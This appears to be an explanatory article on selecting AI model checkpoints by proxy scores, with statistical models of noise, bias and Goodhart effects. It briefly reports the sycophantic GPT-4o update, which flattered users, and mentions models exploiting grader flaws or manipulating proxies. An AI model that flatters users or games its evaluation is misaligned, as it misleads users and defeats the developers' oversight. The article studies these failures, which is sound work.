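# Selecting AI checkpoints and hyperparameters by proxy criteria, and the bias that remains

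## How one model is chosen from many

Model selection is the step in machine learning at which a developer chooses one of several trained models to keep. A team that trains a language model, for instance, ends up with copies saved at different moments, versions trained under different settings, and repeat runs that differ only in their random numbers. Each of these models is a *candidate*. The team wants to keep the candidate with the highest *target quality*, the property it actually cares about, such as accuracy on new tasks or honesty. Often nobody can measure that property directly, so the team chooses by a *proxy criterion*, a measurable score that stands in for it. This score can be wrong by chance when the team computes it on few examples, or because it rises with something other than target quality. Using more examples reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

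### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. At intervals, the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained existing language models further on small sets of worked examples (fine-tuning) and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end. Each run produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and in the median run the best was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. An early checkpoint may have had too little training, while a late one may have overfit, meaning that it adapted to accidents of the training examples that do not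 recur elsewhere.

Before training starts, the developer also chooses the *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training does not learn. They include the learning rate, which governs the size of each step, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Trying four learning rates means four runs, each with its own checkpoints.

Two training runs with the same hyperparameters still produce different models, because each run uses random numbers to set the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. The computer generates these numbers from another number, called the *seed*. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the seeds. They used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, and ran every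 combination. The two contributed about equally to the variation in results, although the new weights made up only 0.0006% of the model. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best run reached 77.3% on held-out examples, compared with about 70% for the same model in earlier publications. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar balance in pre-training, the long first phase of a language model's training. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed, so either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together.

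Some of this variation is chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their lead was almost entirely luck. Seeds did affect quality where fine-tuning was unstable, as with the large version of BERT that Dodge and colleagues had used, and where the test data differed in kind from the training data. Fine-tuning also seems to have been unstable in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where three runs of one configuration, fine-tuned to reason in Greek, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The test's sampling error was about 3.4 points either way, and the gap between the runs was larger than the effect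 of any change in data or recipe they studied.

### Choosing on held-out data

A model's score on its training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, because its weights have been adjusted to fit the training examples. Developers therefore compare candidates on a *validation set*, which contains examples not used to adjust the weights. They don't use a third set, the test set, until the choice is final. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) describes an ordinary case, a comparison of four network architectures. For each architecture, the researchers tried four learning rates with five seeds each and kept the rate with the highest mean validation accuracy. They then trained ten new runs at that rate, chose the checkpoint with the best validation result from each run, and scored it once on the test set.

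The test set has to be separate because the winner's lead is usually partly due to luck on the examples used to choose it. To measure this effect, Chang and colleagues split their evaluation questions in two and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other.

Fresh examples do not help, however, if they are the wrong examples or if the score on them measures the wrong thing. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, distinguish the loss that drives training, the criterion that ranks checkpoints on the validation set, and the metric that defines success for the finished model. In many projects these are different formulas, so the checkpoint that is best by one may not be best by another. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single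 Run*, show how the choice of examples matters. They trained a speech recogniser with six seeds on recordings of audiobooks. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a speech collection from another source, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who followed custom and chose the seed with the lowest error on the held-out audiobooks would have kept the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

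### Why target quality is often out of reach

A *gold label* is a trusted judgment of target quality, such as a radiologist's diagnosis or an expert's verdict on a proof. Gold labels take time and money to collect. According to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), even methods designed to choose a model with few labels have often needed several hundred to several thousand. Many projects have far fewer. *TrialJev* (2026) is a system that scores whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, and its developers chose checkpoints by the loss on 15 patients. In one run, that loss varied between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the developers call its minimum a noisy choice.

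Other projects have labels only for data from a different source. A hospital may want to use a classifier trained on diagnosed scans from elsewhere, while its own scans have no diagnoses. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, reproduced this situation with brain scans and chest X-rays. Nine training algorithms, three settings of each and 50 checkpoints per run gave them 1,350 candidates. They chose among these with criteria that need no diagnoses from the new site, and used the true diagnoses only to grade the choices afterwards. Models chosen with the best existing criterion were on average 9.3 points less accurate than the best candidate. Their own criterion, based on agreement between candidates, reduced the shortfall to 6.4 points.

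Sometimes the target quality does not exist yet. The developer of a base model, which has only been pre-trained, cares how good the model will be after fine-tuning. In *No Second Run* (2026), the base model's average score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 between two checkpoints, while the average score after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Choosing by base score would have kept the checkpoint that was worse after fine-tuning. However, both differences are small, and the experimenters varied the amount of fine-tuning with the stage of training, so the evidence is only suggestive.

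The hardest cases are those where people can see the output but cannot judge it reliably. A reviewer may be unable to check a long program, and a user may like an answer because it is flattering. OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is an example. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company tested each candidate on benchmark datasets before a launch. Its own experts also talked with the model in what they called "vibe checks", according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Expert testers reported that the new model "felt slightly off". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had given positive signals. The update turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

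### The procedure and its errors

Whatever the criterion, selection by proxy follows the same four steps:

1. Make the candidates, by saving checkpoints and by varying hyperparameters and seeds.
2. Score every candidate with the proxy criterion on the same sample of examples.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score (or the lowest, if the score is a loss).
4. Deploy it.

Some developers depart from the third step. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens text for coding assistants. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out segments. The final checkpoint overlapped most with the reference texts by two standard measures, but the developers released an earlier one because it was the only one that had passed all four trials on real work. They could not have made this correction without the trials, which were better evidence than the overlap scores.

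The table gives invented figures for four checkpoints of a model that answers medical questions. The developer uses an automatic judge to mark 200 answers from each checkpoint as acceptable or not. The third column shows the percentage of answers the same judge would accept if it could mark an unlimited number, and the last column shows the percentage a panel of doctors would accept.

| Checkpoint | Judge's score, 200 answers | Judge's score, unlimited answers | Target quality |
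|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 68 | 64 |
| B | 73 | 74 | 70 |
| C | 78 | 76 | 72 |
| D | 80 | 79 | 67 |

The developer sees only the second column and keeps D, although C is the best model. *Sampling noise* is the part of a score's error that shrinks as the developer scores more examples. For C it is 2 points, the difference between its score of 78 and the 76 it would get with unlimited examples. *Criterion bias* is the part that stays however many examples the developer scores. It is 4 points for A, B and C, and 12 for D, perhaps because D writes in a confident style that the judge model tends to accept. The 4 points that all the checkpoints share don't affect the ranking, but the extra 8 points for D put it ahead of C. Noise slightly favours C in this sample, and with unlimited examples D would still win, by 79 to 76.

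*Selection regret* is the target quality of the best candidate minus that of the candidate chosen. Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, write it as

$$R_{\text{sel}} = Q(A^*) - Q(A_s),$$

where $Q$ is performance on the data that matter, $A^*$ the best candidate and $A_s$ the selected one. In the table it is 72 − 67 = 5 points. A developer who had drawn one of the four checkpoints at random would have lost 3.75 points on average, so here the proxy is worse than no criterion at all. Computing regret requires gold labels, which is why the figures for it come from experiments in which researchers have the labels and withhold them from the selection. Lin and colleagues had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. Performance fell by as much as 47% when the choice among the finished programs rested on the score that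 had guided the agents' search.

Selecting among finished models by a score leaves their weights unchanged, whereas training on the score changes the weights to raise it. A project can do both. *PragReST* (2026) used the same model judge to supply the reward during training and to select the checkpoint, on questions held out from training.

### The kinds of criterion

The most common proxies are loss and accuracy on a validation set. For example, a developer might keep the checkpoint that solves the most of 300 held-out arithmetic problems. When answers have no single correct form, the score can come from a *reward model*, which is trained on people's preference judgments to score outputs. OpenAI used one to choose among versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A general-purpose language model can also be instructed to grade answers, in which case it is called an AI judge.

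Cluster analysis, which sorts data into groups that nobody has defined beforehand, has its own tradition of such scores. It has no target outcome for measuring accuracy, and Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* that this makes it harder to compare models and choose hyperparameters. Analysts instead use a *validity index*, a formula that scores how well a grouping fits the data (an internal index) or labels already known (an external one). A biologist might choose five cell types rather than six because five give tighter and better separated groups. Developers of neural networks have borrowed these formulas as *label-free scores*, which are computed from inputs and model outputs alone, for example by keeping the image classifier whose internal representations of unlabelled pictures form the most distinct clusters.

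When people cannot check the answers, developers can use weak labels, which are judgments that are easy to collect but known to contain errors, such as a smaller model's answers. They can also select for consistency by keeping the checkpoint that most often agrees with the majority of the others. To select for honesty or safe conduct, they may use an alignment test and keep the candidate that makes the fewest false statements in scenarios built to elicit deception.

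## Why more data removes noise but not bias

The automatic judge in the medical example would rank checkpoint D above the better C however many answers it marked. To see why, write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its target quality, $b_i$ the criterion bias and $e_i$ the sampling noise. For C the sum is 72 + 4 + 2 = 78, and for D it is 67 + 12 + 1 = 80.

### What shrinks with more examples

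A score is usually an average over $n$ examples. Suppose that a candidate's marks on single examples have variance $v_i$ and that the developer draws the examples independently. The noise in the average then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_i) = \frac{v_i}{n}.$$

The standard deviation of an average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. If a judge accepts three answers in four, each mark (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average then has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 200 answers and 0.3 with 20,000. Examples that resemble one another reduce the noise less than independent ones. The 305 validation examples that Chang and colleagues used for one mathematics benchmark came from only 244 distinct questions.

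The bias $b_i$ does not depend on the sample size $n$, so a larger sample brings the score closer to $q_i + b_i$, but not necessarily to $q_i$.

The choice itself depends only on differences between candidates:

$$s_i - s_j = (q_i - q_j) + (b_i - b_j) + (e_i - e_j).$$

A bias that is equal for all candidates therefore cancels out, as the 4 points shared by all the medical checkpoints did. Some of the noise also cancels out when the developer scores all candidates on the same examples, because an unusually hard question lowers every candidate's score.

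### How much of the winner's lead is real

The candidate with the highest score may owe its lead to quality, to bias or to luck, and usually to some of each. The expected size of each part is easy to calculate if $q$, $b$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviations $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$ for every candidate. The scores are then normal as well, with standard deviation

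$$\sigma_s = \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Let $m_k$ be the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, the highest of $k$ scores lies $m_k\sigma_s$ above the mean score.

To divide this lead, consider a candidate whose score lies $x$ points above the mean. Its quality lies on average $x\,\sigma_q^2/\sigma_s^2$ above the mean. This is ordinary linear regression of quality on score. The slope is the covariance of $q$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$, and the covariance is simply $\sigma_q^2$, because $q$ is independent of the other two terms. The same slope applies to the winner, since the developer chose by score alone and winning reveals nothing further about the candidate's quality. Multiplying the average lead $m_k\sigma_s$ by the slope, and doing the same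 for $b$ and $e$, gives

$$\text{quality: } m_k\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \text{bias: } m_k\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \text{noise: } m_k\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s}.$$

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same slope for a reward model whose score is the true score plus a single independent normal error. The underlying formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

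Suppose a developer compares ten candidates whose quality, bias and noise have standard deviations of 2, 1.5 and 3 points. Their scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 2.25 + 9} = 3.9$ points. The table gives the expected averages with this amount of data and with 100 times as much.

| Points | Original data | 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 3.0 | 0.3 |
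| Winner's score above the average | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| – part due to quality | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| – part due to bias | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| – part due to noise | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Selection regret | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The bias part grows by half, although each candidate's bias is unchanged, because more data changes which candidate tends to win. With the original data, noise makes up 59% of the variance of the scores, and it is as likely to favor a candidate with low bias as one with high bias. With 100 times the data, the winner is nearly always the candidate with the highest $q + b$, which can be high because of bias as well as quality. In the formula, $\sigma_b^2$ stays at 2.25 while the divisor $\sigma_s$ falls from 3.9 to 2.5. The quality part grows by the same factor, so the ratio of quality to bias stays at 4 to 2.25. Bias therefore makes up 36% of the lead that would persist on fresh examples, whatever the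 sample size.

The extra data still help the developer choose a better model. The best of ten candidates lies on average 1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points above the mean, so regret falls from 1.5 points to 0.63. Unlimited data would reduce it only to 0.62, and reducing it further requires a better criterion. Wen and colleagues found a similar limit in practice when they tested how well reward models' accuracy on test sets predicted the quality lost by relying on each model. Larger test sets improved the prediction at first, but the improvement levelled off.

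### The optimizer's curse

With the original data, the developer who takes the winner's 6.0-point lead at face value can expect to be disappointed by 4.4 points. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this kind of disappointment in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. They showed that even with unbiased estimates ($b = 0$ throughout), the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive.

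Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 ($m_3$), all of which is disappointment. With 30 options the figure is about 2. The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. Smith and Winkler acknowledged in their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that it weakens more slowly than they first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

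In their Bayesian remedy, the analyst starts from a prior, an assumption about how much the options are likely to differ, and pulls each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. In the normal model this means multiplying each lead by $\sigma_q^2/\sigma_s^2$, here 0.26, which cuts the winner's lead from 6.0 points to 1.6. The analyst can also use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the spread of all the estimates helps to set the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a paper the blogger published a year after theirs.

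This adjustment corrects the developer's expectations but often doesn't change the choice. If all candidates have equally noisy scores, it shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The order can change only when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a very reliable label of 50. The other nine labels may be wrong by almost 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of these boxes contained 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice. A checkpoint with a high score on 50 examples deserves the same suspicion when compared with one that has a slightly lower score on 2,000.

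Another objection is that the adjusted estimates still depend on prior judgments and on knowing how uncertain the estimates are. This objection is stronger when the criterion is biased. By scoring the ten candidates on several fresh samples, the developer can learn that 9 of the 15.25 units of variance are noise and that 6.25 persist. But the developer can't tell from the scores that 4 of the 6.25 units come from quality and 2.25 from bias. If the developer treats all 6.25 as quality, the adjusted lead is 2.5 points instead of 1.6, and the extra 0.9 is due to bias. Separating quality from bias requires outside evidence, such as gold labels for some of the candidates.

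### Steadier scores and steadier choices

When developers say that more data "reduce the variance" of selection, they may mean that the score is steadier, or that the quality of the model they keep varies less. The two can differ widely. In the normal model, the variance of the winner's quality over many selections, each with ten new candidates, is

$$\sigma_q^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s^2}(1 - v_k)\right],$$

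where $v_k$ is the variance of the maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, 0.34 for ten. With 100 times the data, the standard deviation of the noise falls to a tenth, from 3 points to 0.3. The standard deviation of the winner's quality falls only from 1.8 points to 1.5. It would be 2.0 if the developer drew a candidate at random and 1.2 with a perfect criterion.

If the candidates stay the same and only the validation examples change, the variation can disappear while the error remains. With unlimited answers, the medical judge would always choose D, losing 5 points each time.

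Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated artificial data for which they could compute a classifier's true error, and chose the classifier's two hyperparameters by the error on a validation set. They repeated this with 100 validation sets of 64 examples and 100 of 256. The larger sets led to settings closer to the best one, and the true error of the chosen classifiers varied less. More data improved the choice of settings because the criterion was almost free of bias, since the validation examples came from the same source as the target data and the criterion measured the same kind of error as the target.

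Cawley and Talbot split a criterion's expected squared error into squared bias and variance, and argue that low variance is at least as important for selection as lack of bias. The criterion needs to reach its best value near the best model, and a biased but steady criterion can do this more reliably than an unbiased, noisy one. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves, but we can quantify it with the normal model. An alternative to the automatic judge of the worked example is a panel of doctors who have no bias but can read so few answers that their noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The judge's winner is on average 1.6 points better than the mean, and the panel's is 1.4 points better. With about three times as much data for both, the two winners are equally good on average. With 100 times as much, the panel's winner is 3.0 points above the mean and the judge's is 2.4. The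 biased judge is therefore a sensible choice when data are scarce, but it loses its advantage as data accumulate.

Noise can also cause overfitting in model selection, which means continuing to improve the criterion after target quality has begun to fall. Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 samples of 64 examples. For each sample, they adjusted the hyperparameters over 100 steps to lower the four-fold cross-validation error. On average, this error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

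Having more hyperparameters made it easier for the search to overfit. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every input feature. The flexible version could reproduce anything the simple one did, yet it had a significantly lower test error on only one dataset, while the simple one did significantly better on most of the others. On a dataset of heart patients, with 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible version had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

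The normal model cannot produce such a decline. When all candidates come from the same distribution, $m_k$ rises with the number of candidates, and so does the expected quality of the winner. Cawley and Talbot's search did not draw from a fixed distribution, because each step moved it further towards settings that fitted chance features of the sample.

### Averaging several criteria

If more examples leave the bias in place, a developer might add more criteria. Suppose the developer averages $J$ criteria that each have a bias of standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and that the biases of any two have correlation $\rho$ across candidates. The variance of the average bias is

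$$\sigma_b^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as the number of criteria grows, just as noise shrinks with the number of examples. The first term remains because it comes from errors that the criteria share.

With ten candidates, unlimited data and the standard deviations used above, selecting by a single criterion yields a model 2.5 points better than the mean. Using four criteria with independent biases raises this to 2.9, close to the 3.1 of a perfect criterion. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, four criteria reach 2.6, and adding more cannot raise the gain above 2.7.

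Shared errors are easy to mistake for confirmation. Four AI judges trained on similar text may all favour a confident style and so all rank D first. Their agreement would persuade the developer that D is the best checkpoint, even though it comes from one shared preference. The same limit applies to an ensemble of reward models. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggest combining several proxies to make selection more robust, partly through "natural variance reduction". According to the formula, combining proxies reduces only the part of the error that they do not share.

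### Goodhart's law and the limits of the normal model

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two that matter here. *Regressional Goodhart* occurs whenever proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates are on average better than the rest, but not by as much as their height suggests. The normal model describes this effect.

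*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike those on which the proxy matched the goal. A judge whose marks matched the doctors' on one-page answers may fail on ten-page ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, since Bayesian adjustment accounts for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes abruptly.

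The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal kind as one in which proxy and goal are related but neither causes the other, so changing one may not change the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but a reward model that has learned to reward length will then select long answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, an agent manipulates the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

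Wen and colleagues found cases that regressional Goodhart alone does not explain. They trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. They treated each reward model's score in turn as the true measure of quality, and used each of the others to pick the best of up to 1,280 answers to each question. Under the normal model, the true score of the chosen answer should keep rising as the number of answers grows. It hardly ever fell when one of the reward models supplied the true score, but when the true score came from another, trained with 15% of its labels reversed, it fell for nearly every reward model used to pick answers.

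One possible cause of such a decline is a bias with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred, regardless of quality, gains 30 points by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and that everything else is as in the worked example with unlimited data. Such a candidate appears in 10% of selections from ten candidates and 63% of selections from a hundred, and it wins whenever it appears. As the number of candidates rises from ten to a hundred, the winner's expected lead in quality falls from 2.2 to 1.7 points. Without the flaw, it would have risen from 2.5 to 4.0.

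El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of strong selection depends on the tail of the error, which is the difference between proxy and goal. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection by the proxy becomes useless for the goal, and *strong* when it becomes harmful. Their analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and construct a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors tend to occur where quality is low. As the proxy score rises without limit, expected quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is *less* heavy. This shows how much the outcome depends on the link between error and quality, but a single constructed example does not show how common such links are among real models.

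Even without heavy tails, a correlation between bias and quality changes the result. Let $c$ be the covariance of $q$ and $b$. With unlimited data and normal distributions, the fraction of the winner's lead that is quality becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + c}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2c},$$

the coefficient that Majka and El-Mhamdi derive. A negative covariance usually makes this fraction larger, so a given score indicates a better model. It does not follow that the developer ends up with a better one. Quality and bias now partly cancel, the scores lie closer together, and the highest of ten stands out less. In the worked example, the winner's lead in quality is 2.1 points at a correlation of −0.5, 2.5 at zero and 2.8 at +0.5.

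If the bias varies more than quality does, choosing the top scorer can even lower expected quality. For example, a judge used to select for honesty might mark down answers that admit uncertainty. If its bias has a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of −0.8 with honesty, the winner of ten candidates is on average 0.7 points less honest than the mean, so the developer would do better to choose at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that quality varies more than the error.

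Checkpoints from a single run also depart from the model because they form a sequence. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so 30 of them offer less choice than 30 independent candidates, and $m_{30}$ overstates the winner's lead. Bias can also drift during training. Suppose quality peaks at the sixth checkpoint and then falls by 0.5 points per checkpoint, while growing confidence in the answers adds 0.8 points per checkpoint to the judge's score. The score still rises by 0.3 points per checkpoint, so a developer who selects by score keeps the last one, even with unlimited data.

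The drift can also favour checkpoints that are too early. When Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints for mathematics by validation loss, using about ten times as many validation examples raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by only 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from chance. That accuracy was still 0.70 points below the final checkpoint's.

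## Validation loss and held-out accuracy as the criterion

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often differs from the one with the highest validation accuracy. Both scores use the same held-out questions and reference answers, but loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, while accuracy depends on whether the answer the model writes is correct.

### How loss and accuracy can both rise

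A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The usual validation loss for a fine-tuned model is the *negative log-likelihood* of the reference answers. The developer gives the model a question and the reference answer up to some point, notes the probability $p_j$ of the token that actually follows, and repeats this for all $N$ tokens:

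$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_j.$$

The loss is zero if every probability is 1, and it grows without limit as any of them approaches 0. Some papers report *perplexity*, the exponential of this loss, which ranks checkpoints in the same order.

To measure *exact-match accuracy*, the model writes its own answer to each question. A program puts the answer into a standard form, so that "1,200" and "1200" count as the same, and checks whether it equals the reference answer.

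Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints on ten yes-or-no questions. The early checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on three, so it gets 70% right and has an average loss of 0.63. The late checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. It gets 80% right, but its average loss is 0.93, nearly all of it from the two confident mistakes. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in real classifiers, where a few examples with extreme losses raised the average loss while accuracy held steady or improved.

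Validation loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy when answers are long. In a worked solution to a maths problem, only the last few tokens state the result, but the loss gives every token equal weight. A model that sets out its solutions differently from the reference text may assign that text a lower probability and still reach the right result more often. The loss also doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes, because the model is always given the correct text up to the token being scored.

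### Three selection rules on the same checkpoints

Chang and colleagues finished all training first, then varied only the number of validation examples to measure how much each criterion gains from more of them. Their main analysis covers 60 runs in 19 configurations, each a combination of model, task and training method. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on fewer than 3,000 worked maths solutions, then tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) or MATH-500 (harder competition problems).

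They compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint from each run. The loss rule takes the checkpoint with the lowest negative log-likelihood, and the accuracy rule takes the one with the most exact matches. The agreement rule needs no reference answers. It takes the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. If $a_t(x)$ is the answer of checkpoint $c_t$ to question $x$, and $T$ is the number of checkpoints, the most common answer and the agreement score over a set of questions $J$ are

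$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_t(x) = a], \qquad s(c_t) = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{x \in J}\mathbf{1}[a_t(x) = a^*(x)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if five checkpoints answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 18, the three that answered 12 each score a point. They score it even if the correct answer is 15, so errors that most checkpoints share count in a checkpoint's favour.

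The full validation sets held 305 to 313 examples. Chang and colleagues put each set into 200 random orders and applied every rule to the first 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples and then to the whole set. They scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions and subtracted the accuracy of the same run's last checkpoint from each score. The table gives the average differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling the configurations.

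| Rule | Against last checkpoint, 32 examples | Against last checkpoint, all examples | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.31 (−0.71 to +0.06) | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.32 (+0.10 to +0.56) |
| Agreement | −0.14 (−0.40 to +0.12) | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.29 (+0.11 to +0.50) |
| Loss | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.14) | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.05 (−0.05 to +0.14) |

About ten times as much data improved the accuracy and agreement rules by roughly 0.3 points each but did not clearly improve the loss rule. With all the examples, the accuracy rule's checkpoints were 0.71 points better than the loss rule's (0.25 to 1.22), and the agreement rule's were 0.85 points better than the loss rule's (0.36 to 1.40).

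Neither of the two better rules clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data. The intervals for both differences include zero, so either rule may help slightly, hurt slightly or do nothing. On average, the accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and did worse in the other 10.

The selection data greatly overstated the benefit of choosing a checkpoint. When Chang and colleagues split the evaluation questions of 75 runs in two, the most accurate checkpoint's lead fell from 1.33 points on the half used for selection to 0.05 on the unseen half (−0.22 to +0.34). The agreement rule's lead fell from 0.28 points to −0.03. The typical spread of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer can gain from selection. Some of the spread is luck, and some probably comes from undertrained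 early checkpoints, which a developer can avoid by keeping the last one.

The maths results came from a reanalysis of existing runs, so Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a procedure they had fixed before training. They trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, chose checkpoints with 32 or 1,024 validation questions, and tested the chosen checkpoints on 4,000 other questions. Using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 raised the accuracy rule's result by 0.87 points (0.55 to 1.32) and the agreement rule's by 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37). With 1,024 questions, both rules again beat the loss rule by a little over a point. Their leads over the last checkpoint were 0.09 and 0.12 points, and both intervals again included zero. These intervals are less reliable than they appear because the replication covers only four configurations.

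### How far this shows criterion bias

In the maths runs, the loss rule behaved much as the normal model predicts for a score with little noise and a bias that differs between checkpoints. As the validation set grew, the checkpoints it picked scored 0.75, 0.74, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.70 points below the last checkpoint. If sampling noise had caused this shortfall, ten times the data should have removed much of it.

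Chang and colleagues also ruled out two technical explanations for the loss rule's poor performance. One was that they had computed the loss on at most 512 tokens per example, but using the complete answers led to the same choice in all 60 runs. The other was that the rule had too many checkpoints to choose from, but when they kept only every second, third or fourth checkpoint in the 75-run set, the shortfall was still 0.84, 0.77 and 0.57 points.

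The validation examples might contribute to the bias. They came from MetaMathQA, which includes rewritten versions of existing maths problems, and not from the test sets. But the examples alone cannot explain the difference between the rules, because the accuracy and agreement rules used the same questions without a clear shortfall.

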